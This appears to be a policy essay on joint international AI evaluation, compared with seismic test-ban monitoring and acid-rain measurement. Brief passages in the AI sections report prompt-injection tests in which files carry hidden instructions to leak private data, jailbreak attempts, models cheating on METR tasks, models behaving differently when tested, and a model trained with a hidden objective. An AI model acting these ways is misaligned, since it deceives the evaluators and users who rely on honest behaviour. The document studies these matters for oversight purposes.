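Government institutes for testing AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

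The members have published three joint exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described this as a way to learn about joint testing, not to produce new results. The teams met every week and wrote down their choices, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* listed the effect of minor differences in method among the issues the exercise raised. For example, if the correct answer is "18" and the model writes "18 dollars", one institute's software may accept the answer and another's may mark it wrong.

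The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Singapore led it and put about 700 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another AI model and people who knew the language each graded every answer as acceptable or not. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

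The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on 5 per cent of the answers or less. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

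Human graders in different countries also apply different rules. One prompt concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which the test treated as a breach of copyright. The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so careful graders in the two countries could mark the same answer differently and each be right under their own country's law.

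This exercise is weaker evidence of reproducibility than its size suggests. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute mostly graded the answers in its own language. A gap between the French and Korean scores might therefore come from the models or from the graders. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. Japan and Australia also ran independent tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing set-ups, which is closer to what the Finnish chemists did.

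### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. In one part, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were direct requests for help with fraud. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send somebody's private data elsewhere. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent.

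Each figure comes from a single run. A rough 95 per cent margin for a pass rate p on n tasks is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

That is about 8 percentage points either way for the better model's average of 46 per cent on 156 tasks. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the best and worst languages, but it could easily explain a difference of three or four points between two languages.

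Grading was harder than for plain answers. One AI grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. If a grader wrongly passes 20 tasks in every 100 and wrongly fails 5, the model scores 15 points higher than it should.

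The cybersecurity part, which the United Kingdom led, came closest to an interlaboratory comparison. The British, Australian and EU institutes first ran two models with the same settings on two sets of hacking exercises, to check that their set-ups matched. They then varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature worsened one model's performance but not the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could read and write hardly helped either model, although the better one had usually reached the limit on the hard tasks it failed. Seah and colleagues found these small effects somewhat unexpected. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants a common test, but they come from two models that could solve few of the hard tasks under any settings.

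Repeatability was a bigger problem. Each model attempted every task ten times, and on the easier set of 79 tasks, one model got mixed results on 39 and the other on 45. The way an institute combines the attempts can therefore change the reported score greatly. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score is 20 per cent, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The second figure is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

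In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked at who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led each one also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it.

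They argue that an institute which only supplies tasks or translations can't evaluate AI independently, and that each participant should have direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Their records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Still, a designated chemical laboratory does the entire analysis on its own instruments, and most members of the Network have not yet done the equivalent together.

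### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document covers automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It tells evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they start, check that the test measures it, compare automated grades with human ones on a sample, and report uncertainty. It also tells them to keep full records, including the exact version of the model and every setting, so that somebody else can repeat the test.

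The guidance is most specific about how to elicit a model's best performance. Evaluators who adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for their reported results will overstate what the model can do. The guidance therefore suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result.

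With a benchmark of 200 questions, that could leave 50 for the final result. By the formula above, a score of 50 per cent on 50 questions has a margin of about 14 points either way. Two institutes could follow the advice and report 40 and 60 per cent for the same model by chance alone. According to the guidance, the number of questions matters more than the percentage split, and evaluators should work out beforehand how many they need.

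It also leaves open whether evaluators should use the same prompts and settings for every model. They should always grade answers by the same criteria, but the choice of prompts and settings depends on their purpose. Identical settings make for a fair comparison, while settings chosen for each model give a better idea of what it can do. A treaty would have to choose between these approaches.

The document leaves out much of what governments worry about. It excludes tests of agents, safeguards, and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It also excludes studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and advice on how to interpret results. An institute can use it to produce a sound score, but not to judge whether that score indicates danger. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as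 the next priority.

After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded that members wanted evaluators to publish their methods, but hadn't agreed on how flexible a report template should be or on what to keep secret. Unlike a chemical reference sample, which stays as good however many laboratories analyse it, test questions can become less useful once published, because a model that trains on them may score well without having become more able. But keeping the questions secret makes results harder to reproduce, because outsiders can't check the test.

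### One model, several scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it can remember of earlier moves. The foundation got the lower score with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher one with a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

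Neither score is wrong, but if a treaty required special safeguards for any model that scored above 80 per cent, Astra would need them under one harness but not the other. The higher score is better for assessing danger, because a capable user could build a similar harness, while the lower score is better for comparing companies.

How testers score cheating can matter even more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

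Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The model therefore reaches a 50 per cent success rate under the last two rules but not the first. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a test of honest work, but a model that finds an unexpected way round a restriction has also shown an ability, possibly a worrying one.

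Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even a score that every laboratory can reproduce may not predict how they behave in real use.

### Who does the measuring

The American member of the Network began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and this year became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory.

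The centre has far better access to models than most of its partners. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and other members of the Network could not easily repeat those tests.

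The centre has also worked with the company Scale AI to produce a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The questions remain unpublished so that models can't train on them. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps a person carry out a task, one of the subjects that the Network's guidance leaves out.

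The centre's work in the Network has political as well as scientific aims. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the centre takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government outside the Network therefore has reason to wonder whose interests a common test would serve.

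China and the United States are rivals, but their national standards bodies both vote in a joint committee on AI run by two older standards organizations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In 2025 the committee published a specification that applies established software testing methods to AI systems. NIST hopes to influence such work early. One group in its AI consortium writes "zero drafts", first versions of testing standards for the standards bodies to develop, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

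ISO and IEC standards commonly take about three years to write, which is longer than many AI benchmarks stay useful. They are therefore much better suited to rules on how to document a test or run a laboratory than to the test questions. Chemical laboratories working with the OPCW similarly follow a general ISO/IEC standard on competence, while the OPCW changes the contents of its samples for every test.

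Organisations outside government also evaluate AI. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for independent evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then set out what they thought this would require in an open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, companies should not own the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Companies should let in several organisations with different expertise, give them the same access as senior employees, and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits. Evaluators should be free to publish after a time-limited process in which a company may remove only material such as trade secrets, private data and details that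 endanger security.

The companies' offer differs considerably from the letter's conditions. Every outsider with a senior employee's access is another person who could leak or steal a model, and companies and evaluators will sometimes disagree about what counts as a trade secret. Some of the letter's signatories have interests too, since they lead organisations that could be hired for this work. But if evaluators had no right to publish, a company could let them in and then release only the results it liked. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that such evaluations produce useful results.

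The letter asks for technical expertise but doesn't ask for a test of it. A chemist would want to know whether the evaluators could find a planted fault. Anthropic tried something similar in March 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. They could examine the model's parameters and training data as well as question it, while the fourth team could only question it. Tests like this could help determine how much access evaluators need and which evaluators should get it.

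## Monitoring and assessing together before limits are agreed

Three countries along a polluted river could adopt the same method for measuring mercury without sharing their results. They could also run ten measuring stations together and share every reading. Or they could ask a panel of scientists to weigh existing studies and write a joint assessment of whether the mercury is doing harm. Agreeing on a method requires little more than sending experts to meetings. Running stations together means each government hands over data about its own territory for years. A joint assessment needs no new data, but a government may have to accept conclusions it dislikes.

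### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976, seismologists from rival countries began designing a system to monitor nuclear explosions. They had tested it twice by the time their governments began negotiating the treaty it would serve, more than seventeen years later. Experts had been meeting in Geneva on and off since 1958. Console's *The GSE Story* (2025) recounts that after a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would lead nowhere and the work had to be continuous. Sweden proposed a standing group in April 1976, and countries active in research on seismic verification backed it, according to the Earth Physics Branch's *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1976). The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July.

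The group's mandate was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data, and the centres that would process it. The mandate did not include negotiating a ban. In its third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), the group assumed that others would write the treaty and that the rules for the monitoring system would go into an attached protocol.

Governments appointed the experts, many of whom came from national seismological institutes and so could offer stations and computers. Eleven members of the conference and five invited countries attended the first session in August 1976. The Soviet Union was absent, according to Console's list, but had joined by the following February. By 1984, experts from 30 states had taken part, including China as an observer. The group had a Swedish chairman and a Norwegian secretary, and it adopted its reports by consensus.

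The experts were able to work together partly because they left out the questions that most divided their governments. *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a Canadian delegate's confidential account, describes a debate over how much the international data centres should do. Finland and Norway seemed to want a powerful centre that would analyse all the evidence in detail. A British expert suggested one that would do little more than locate events and pass on data. The Soviet expert said that his country would judge the nature of an event by its own means, and Basham had no doubt that the United States would also insist on making its own decisions. American experts objected to any discussion of how to estimate an explosion's yield, so the group moved the subject to an appendix. The United States would soon begin a long dispute with the Soviet Union over the yields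 of Soviet tests.

Soviet secrecy slowed even the technical work. The group needed to know how much background noise each station recorded, since a noisy station misses weak explosions. The American expert John Filson proposed, half seriously, that everybody send sample recordings to Basham for measurement, in the hope of getting some from the Soviet Union. The Soviet expert replied that this would be too great a burden on Basham, but he promised a list of Soviet stations. The delegates kept reminding each other that offering a station for study did not commit any government to take part later, which made it easier to offer one.

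### Three trials

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations and two kinds of data. For every signal, a station would send a few measurements, such as the arrival time and the size and period of the wave. These were short enough to send by telex over the weather services' existing network. Complete recordings, called waveforms, were far bulkier, so stations would send them only on request. Because calculations of what the network could detect were no substitute for running it, the group also asked for a full-scale experiment, and it eventually held three.

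| Trial | Dates | Countries | Stations | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | 3 |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | 4 |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 45 in early 1996, 60 by the end | 127 in early 1996, 133 by the end | 1 |

The first trial used only the short measurements. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the trial gave the group valuable experience but showed that equipment and standardisation needed much more work. All three took part in these events at the Norwegian institute NORSAR, and Frode Ringdal was the group's secretary for all of its twenty years.

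In August 1986, the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange complete waveforms too, and the second trial tested this on a large scale. A fourth centre, in Canberra, joined the other three. In its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group acknowledged several problems. Stations reported about 65,000 wave arrivals, but the centres matched fewer than half of them to an event. About a fifth of the reports arrived late. Roughly half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network caught many small quarry blasts there and had poor coverage of Africa and South America.

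The four centres in the trial also disagreed with one another. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists appeared in all four centres' reports, and 60 per cent appeared in at least three, so at least two centres had missed each of the rest. A government that disliked one centre's result could have pointed to another's. The group decided that the real system should have a single centre. That decision would have been hard to reach by argument alone, because each host country had spent heavily on its own centre.

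Matching signals to events is difficult because waves from one explosion reach different stations minutes apart, mixed up with waves from earthquakes elsewhere. For the third trial, the centre in Arlington adopted a method that NORSAR had developed in 1989. A computer covers the globe with a grid of 2,562 points and calculates the travel time of waves from each point to each station. If waves from one point take two, five and nine minutes to reach three stations, and those stations report signals at 12:02, 12:05 and 12:09, the signals probably came from an event near that point at noon. The computer declares an event when signals from enough stations fit the same point and time.

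The third trial was more a rehearsal than an experiment. It ran every day for five years and produced bulletins listing 99,212 events, by Console's count. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reported after the first year that a single centre could handle the volume of data, and that in well-covered regions the network detected about what theory predicted. Getting countries to join had taken longer and been harder than expected, and often depended on another country's money or equipment. The centre alone had about 50 staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid.

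Much work also remained on locating events. The aim was to place each one within an area of 1,000 square kilometres (a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres). The later treaty allows inspectors to search an area no larger than that, so a less accurate estimate could lead them to search the wrong place.

### From the third trial to the treaty

Governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in January 1994, in a separate committee of the Conference on Disarmament. The committee's mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required it to take the group's work into account. That March, the group briefed the committee on seismic monitoring and the coming trial, according to the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). For the next two years, diplomats in Geneva discussed a monitoring system while an early version of it ran in Virginia.

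The treaty used the trial's basic design. It provides for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously to one international centre, and 120 auxiliary stations that send it data on request. In early 1996, most of the proposed primary stations were already taking part in the trial. After the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty that September, the centre in Virginia kept operating until a new one in Vienna could take over. The United States gave the Vienna centre the software. The treaty adds three networks, which detect sound waves in the air, sound waves in the oceans, and radioactive particles and gases in the air.

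The treaty also lets each member state judge for itself whether another has broken it, as the Soviet and American experts had wanted in 1977. The centre in Vienna supplies data and locations, and may screen out events that look natural, but does not accuse anyone. The group agreed on methods and ran a system together, but deliberately never wrote a joint assessment of who had tested what.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several of them have not ratified it. Its monitoring network nevertheless detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and by late 2021 the treaty's organisation in Vienna had certified 303 of 337 planned facilities. A monitoring system can evidently keep working even when the legal step it was meant to support fails, provided governments keep paying for it.

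### Seismometers near the test sites

While the official group planned networks, other scientists put instruments much closer to the explosions. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group Paine worked for, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July, American seismologists were recording in Karkaralinsk, a town in Kazakhstan roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. The partners then added two more stations in Kazakhstan and set up three around the test site in Nevada. Private donors initially paid for the work.

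Soviet governments had resisted foreign instruments on their territory for decades, and American officials had long cited this as a reason to doubt that a test ban could be verified. Neither government had negotiated the arrangement. The Reagan administration gave it little help and wanted Soviet scientists to look at its preferred method of measuring yields, which used a cable in a hole near the explosion.

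The stations were seriously limited because they could not record Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had paused its testing in August 1985, and when it resumed in February 1987, Soviet officials had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The seismologists could still record earthquakes and quarry blasts, measure the background noise, and study how well the local rock carried waves. In September 1987, they also recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes that their Soviet colleagues set off for calibration. This work was useful for designing a monitoring network, but monitoring of Soviet tests began only with the official Joint Verification Experiment a year later.

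### Acid rain

When coal or oil burns, the sulphur in it becomes sulphur dioxide, which can travel hundreds of kilometres and then fall as acid. Swedish and Norwegian scientists blamed foreign smoke for killing fish in their lakes, but in the early 1970s Britain and West Germany doubted them. In 1972, the OECD started a measurement programme with eleven western European countries. It combined readings from ground stations and aircraft with emissions estimates and wind records. The results, published in 1977, showed that large amounts of sulphur crossed borders. Five of the countries, including Norway and Sweden, received more sulphur from abroad than from their own emissions.

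The programme left out the communist countries. In 1977, the UN's economic commission for Europe, to which both blocs belonged, began a permanent successor called EMEP. Its stations used common methods for sampling air and rain. A Norwegian institute checked the participating laboratories' analyses by sending them identical samples. Two modelling centres, in Oslo and Moscow, calculated where the sulphur went.

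A monitoring station alone cannot show which country sulphur came from, because sulphur from a Polish power plant looks the same in a Swedish rain gauge as sulphur from a British one. Scientists use a model to trace it to its source, as they did in the 1980s.

1. Each government estimates its emissions, and the modellers assign them to squares on a map of Europe, about 150 kilometres across.
2. For each square, a computer uses weather data to trace arriving air back over the previous four days.
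3. The computer adds sulphur wherever that air passed over emissions, and subtracts what settled on the ground or washed out in rain on the way. It keeps a separate account for each country's sulphur.
4. The modellers add up a year of results and compare the totals with what the stations measured.

The result is a table with a row for each country that receives sulphur and a column for each country that emits it. In symbols,

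Dᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × Eⱼ

where Dᵢ is the sulphur that falls on country i, Eⱼ is what country j emits, aᵢⱼ is the share of j's emissions that falls on i, and bᵢ is sulphur whose origin the model can't determine.

Suppose a country called West emits 1 million tonnes a year, and North, a country downwind of it, emits 100,000. The table might look like this, in thousands of tonnes, with the rest of their emissions falling on the sea or on other countries.

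| Falls on | From West | From North | Unknown origin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 400 | 5 | 30 | 435 |
| North | 150 | 40 | 20 | 210 |

If North halves its own emissions, 20 thousand tonnes less sulphur falls on it, a reduction of about 10 per cent. If West cuts its emissions by 30 per cent, North receives 45 thousand tonnes less, or 21 per cent, without spending anything. North now knows which country to press and roughly how much a concession would help. West also has a reason to act, even if it does not care about its neighbour's lakes. The table shows that nearly all the sulphur that falls on West is its own, so the same 30 per cent cut would reduce West's total by 120 thousand tonnes, or 28 per cent.

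Before such tables existed, a government could accept that sulphur travelled and still deny that its own did much damage. Afterwards, it had to dispute a particular number from a model that both blocs had helped to build. But the tables could not make a country cut its emissions for the benefit of others. Britain could see how much sulphur it exported but had little selfish reason to cut it, because the prevailing winds carry much of its sulphur out over the North Sea and bring little back.

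### The acid rain agreements

The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which more than 30 states signed in November 1979, was a framework convention. Its parties promised to limit air pollution and gradually reduce it "as far as possible", but set no figures or dates. They also promised to support EMEP and exchange data. Each could report either its emissions in each square of a map grid or the amounts of sulphur that crossed its borders. A government that chose the second option did not have to reveal where its industry was, which probably made the convention easier for the Soviet Union to sign.

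The first protocol, in September 1984, required parties to contribute yearly to the costs of EMEP's international centres and set each party's share. Until then, EMEP had relied on voluntary contributions and support from the UN Environment Programme. Governments thus took on a legal duty to pay for measurement before they had agreed to any emission cuts.

The protocol that set the first cuts followed in July 1985. Its parties had to reduce their sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. Fluxes are the amounts that cross borders. Nobody can measure them directly across a continent, so the flux option depended on EMEP's calculations. This option suited the Soviet Union, which could cut emissions near its western border without changing its factories in Siberia.

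The table explains less about the size of the cuts. Every party had the same round target of thirty per cent, whether its sulphur fell on sensitive lakes or in the Atlantic. West Germany, once a leading opponent, had changed sides in 1982 because Germans believed their own forests were dying. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. Negotiators used the table much more directly for the next sulphur protocol, in 1994. By then scientists had mapped critical loads, the amounts of acid that soils and lakes in each area can take without lasting harm. Using the table and these maps, a computer could search for the cheapest set of cuts that would bring deposition closer to the critical loads, and the protocol gave each country a different target.

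EMEP therefore went further than the seismologists had. It began with common methods and shared stations, and eventually told governments who was polluting whom. This was easier for sulphur than for nuclear tests because no country had promised in 1979 to stop exporting sulphur, so a large number in the table was embarrassing but was not evidence of breaking a treaty.

### Joint assessments of AI

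Governments have made more progress with joint assessment of AI than with joint monitoring. Countries at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first edition and more than 100 to the second. Some 30 governments, including China's, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN.

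The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers try to reduce them, but it does not recommend policies. Its writers have the final say over the text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports line by line. This makes the AI report faster to write and harder for any one government to weaken, but it also means no government has accepted the findings by approving the text. The United States took part in the first edition and, according to Bengio, declined to back the second.

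The speed of AI progress has been a problem for the International AI Safety Report, whereas acid deposition over Europe changed slowly enough for a yearly table to stay useful. The report's first edition was finished in early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio had to add a note about the results. Since October 2025, the team has also published shorter updates between editions.

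The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work with a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Each year the panel is to present a summary report, relevant to policy but not prescribing it, to a new UN meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

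The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour, which fits its wish to see the UN at the centre of AI governance. Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the panel, but members do not represent governments, so their presence commits neither country to anything. The panel had only about five months between its appointment and the Geneva meeting, while the seismologists had taken nineteen months over their first report.

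Both bodies write joint assessments, but neither collects its own measurements or has a right of access to any company's models or data centres. To find out how much compute went into a model, they depend on what the developer publishes or on outside estimates. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, had a steady flow of data from government stations but no authority to interpret it.

Countries agree on methods mainly through the Network, and its joint exercises are also the closest they come to running a program together. But each exercise tested a few models over a few weeks or months and then stopped, and China is not a member of the Network.

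No group of governments jointly runs continuous monitoring of advanced AI. The OECD operates a public monitor of AI incidents, which automatically gathers news articles from around the world. It can show that reports of a certain kind of fraud are rising, but it misses incidents that no journalist heard about, and a change in the count may reflect a change in what newspapers cover. Since 2025, the OECD has also published companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire about how they manage risks, but nobody inspects the companies' systems to check those answers.

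Epoch AI, a private research group, estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements, much as an intelligence agency would, but it publishes the results. Its researchers lack the cooperation between rival governments that made the stations in Kazakhstan unusual. They can estimate how much power a building uses from an image of the cooling equipment on its roof, but the image doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

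## How shared measurement builds trust, and when it does not

A government may trust another to keep an agreement because it believes the other wants to, or only because it is confident it would notice cheating. Shared measurement mainly provides that confidence. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that with enough monitoring a state would detect cheating at once and respond, so it would not need to trust the other side's motives. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, use the term "assurance dilemma" for states' lack of confidence that they would notice cheating.

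Measurement reveals much less about intentions. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. The British knew exactly where the bombs had landed, but not that the bombing was an accident. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended.

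### Fewer false alarms

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is breaking a treaty. Its instruments raise an alarm 90 per cent of the time if the rival is cheating, and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the chance of cheating after an alarm:

P = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose 10 per cent of rivals cheat, and an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of those that cheat and 30 per cent of those that comply. Among 1,000 rivals, 90 of the 100 that cheat set off the alarm, but so do 270 of the 900 that comply. Only 90 of the 360 alarms, or 25 per cent, are therefore caused by cheating. If better calibration cuts the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, only 9 compliant rivals set off the alarm, and the share rises to 90 out of 99, or about 91 per cent.

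The instruments detect no more violations than before, but the government can now act on an alarm. The rival also has more reason to comply. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain because a state that complies may be punished anyway. The dispute over Soviet test yields was largely a problem of false alarms, and it eased once both countries had calibrated their measurements.

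Reducing false alarms does little to reassure a government that is already convinced its rival is cheating and thinks the rival is good at hiding it. Suppose the government puts the chance of cheating at 90 per cent and believes its instruments would catch only 10 per cent of violations. Even with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, detecting nothing would lower its estimate only to 89 per cent. American intelligence agencies reasoned much like this about Iraq in 2002. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from them before, so finding little direct evidence of new ones did not surprise them. They concluded, mostly from presumption, that the programmes continued, but Iraq had suspended them by 1996.

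### Settling the procedure before the dispute

Both sides have some reason to choose a sound measurement method before a dispute arises, because neither knows yet whom a given method will favour. Once a dispute has begun, each side will prefer whichever method clears it.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their new missile agreements in private. The next year, American satellites spotted silos of an unfamiliar design in Soviet missile fields. Silos for missiles would have broken the freeze on new launchers, but Soviet officials said these were launch control posts. The Americans kept watching and asking questions, concluded that this was true, and closed the matter in 1977 without making a public charge.

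The same commission could do little about the SS-19 missile, because the two governments had never agreed on what a heavy missile was. A procedure also can't settle how much doubt a government should tolerate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how many earthquakes would look like explosions, but neither number followed from those estimates, because each was a political judgement about acceptable risk.

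Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, adds that politicians sometimes use real uncertainty strategically, as they did with the possibility of muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the geology and engineering would favour a country trying to cheat, and treated any remaining chance of hiding a test as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a country that got caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but better seismometers alone couldn't have settled how much risk was acceptable.

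### Letting in a rival's instruments

A government that is cheating loses nothing by promising to comply, but it may lose a great deal by letting a rival install instruments. Allowing the instruments is therefore evidence of honesty. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is harder for someone with something to hide than for someone without.

Offering to exchange inspectors is a weaker signal than accepting them. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and leave it with the moral high ground.

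Soviet leaders sent a stronger signal in 1986. At a Politburo meeting that August, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. They would "see all that shame", he said. The political leaders outvoted him, and in September the Soviet Union agreed in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors check on military exercises.

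However, the signal may have required less sacrifice from Mikhail Gorbachev than outsiders supposed. His government had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country, and they could even help him supervise his generals. Vaynman has since written a book arguing that domestic changes such as a new leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). If so, a change of leader may explain both the inspections and the better relations that followed.

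A refusal to admit inspectors is hard to interpret when honest governments also have reason to refuse. Suppose again that a rival puts the chance of cheating at 10 per cent, and that 20 per cent of cheats would admit inspectors. If 80 per cent of honest governments would also admit them, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 31 per cent, but if only 30 per cent would, it rises to just 11 per cent. A rival that doesn't know why honest governments refuse will greatly overestimate the chance that a government that refuses is cheating.

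### Experts who bring home the same findings

Leaders seldom understand seismology or atmospheric chemistry, so they ask experts. If the experts advising rival countries use the same methods, their governments may receive much the same account of the facts. Haas (1992) calls such a group an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a field that matters for policy, and they share certain values, beliefs about what causes the problem, criteria for judging evidence, and a practical aim.

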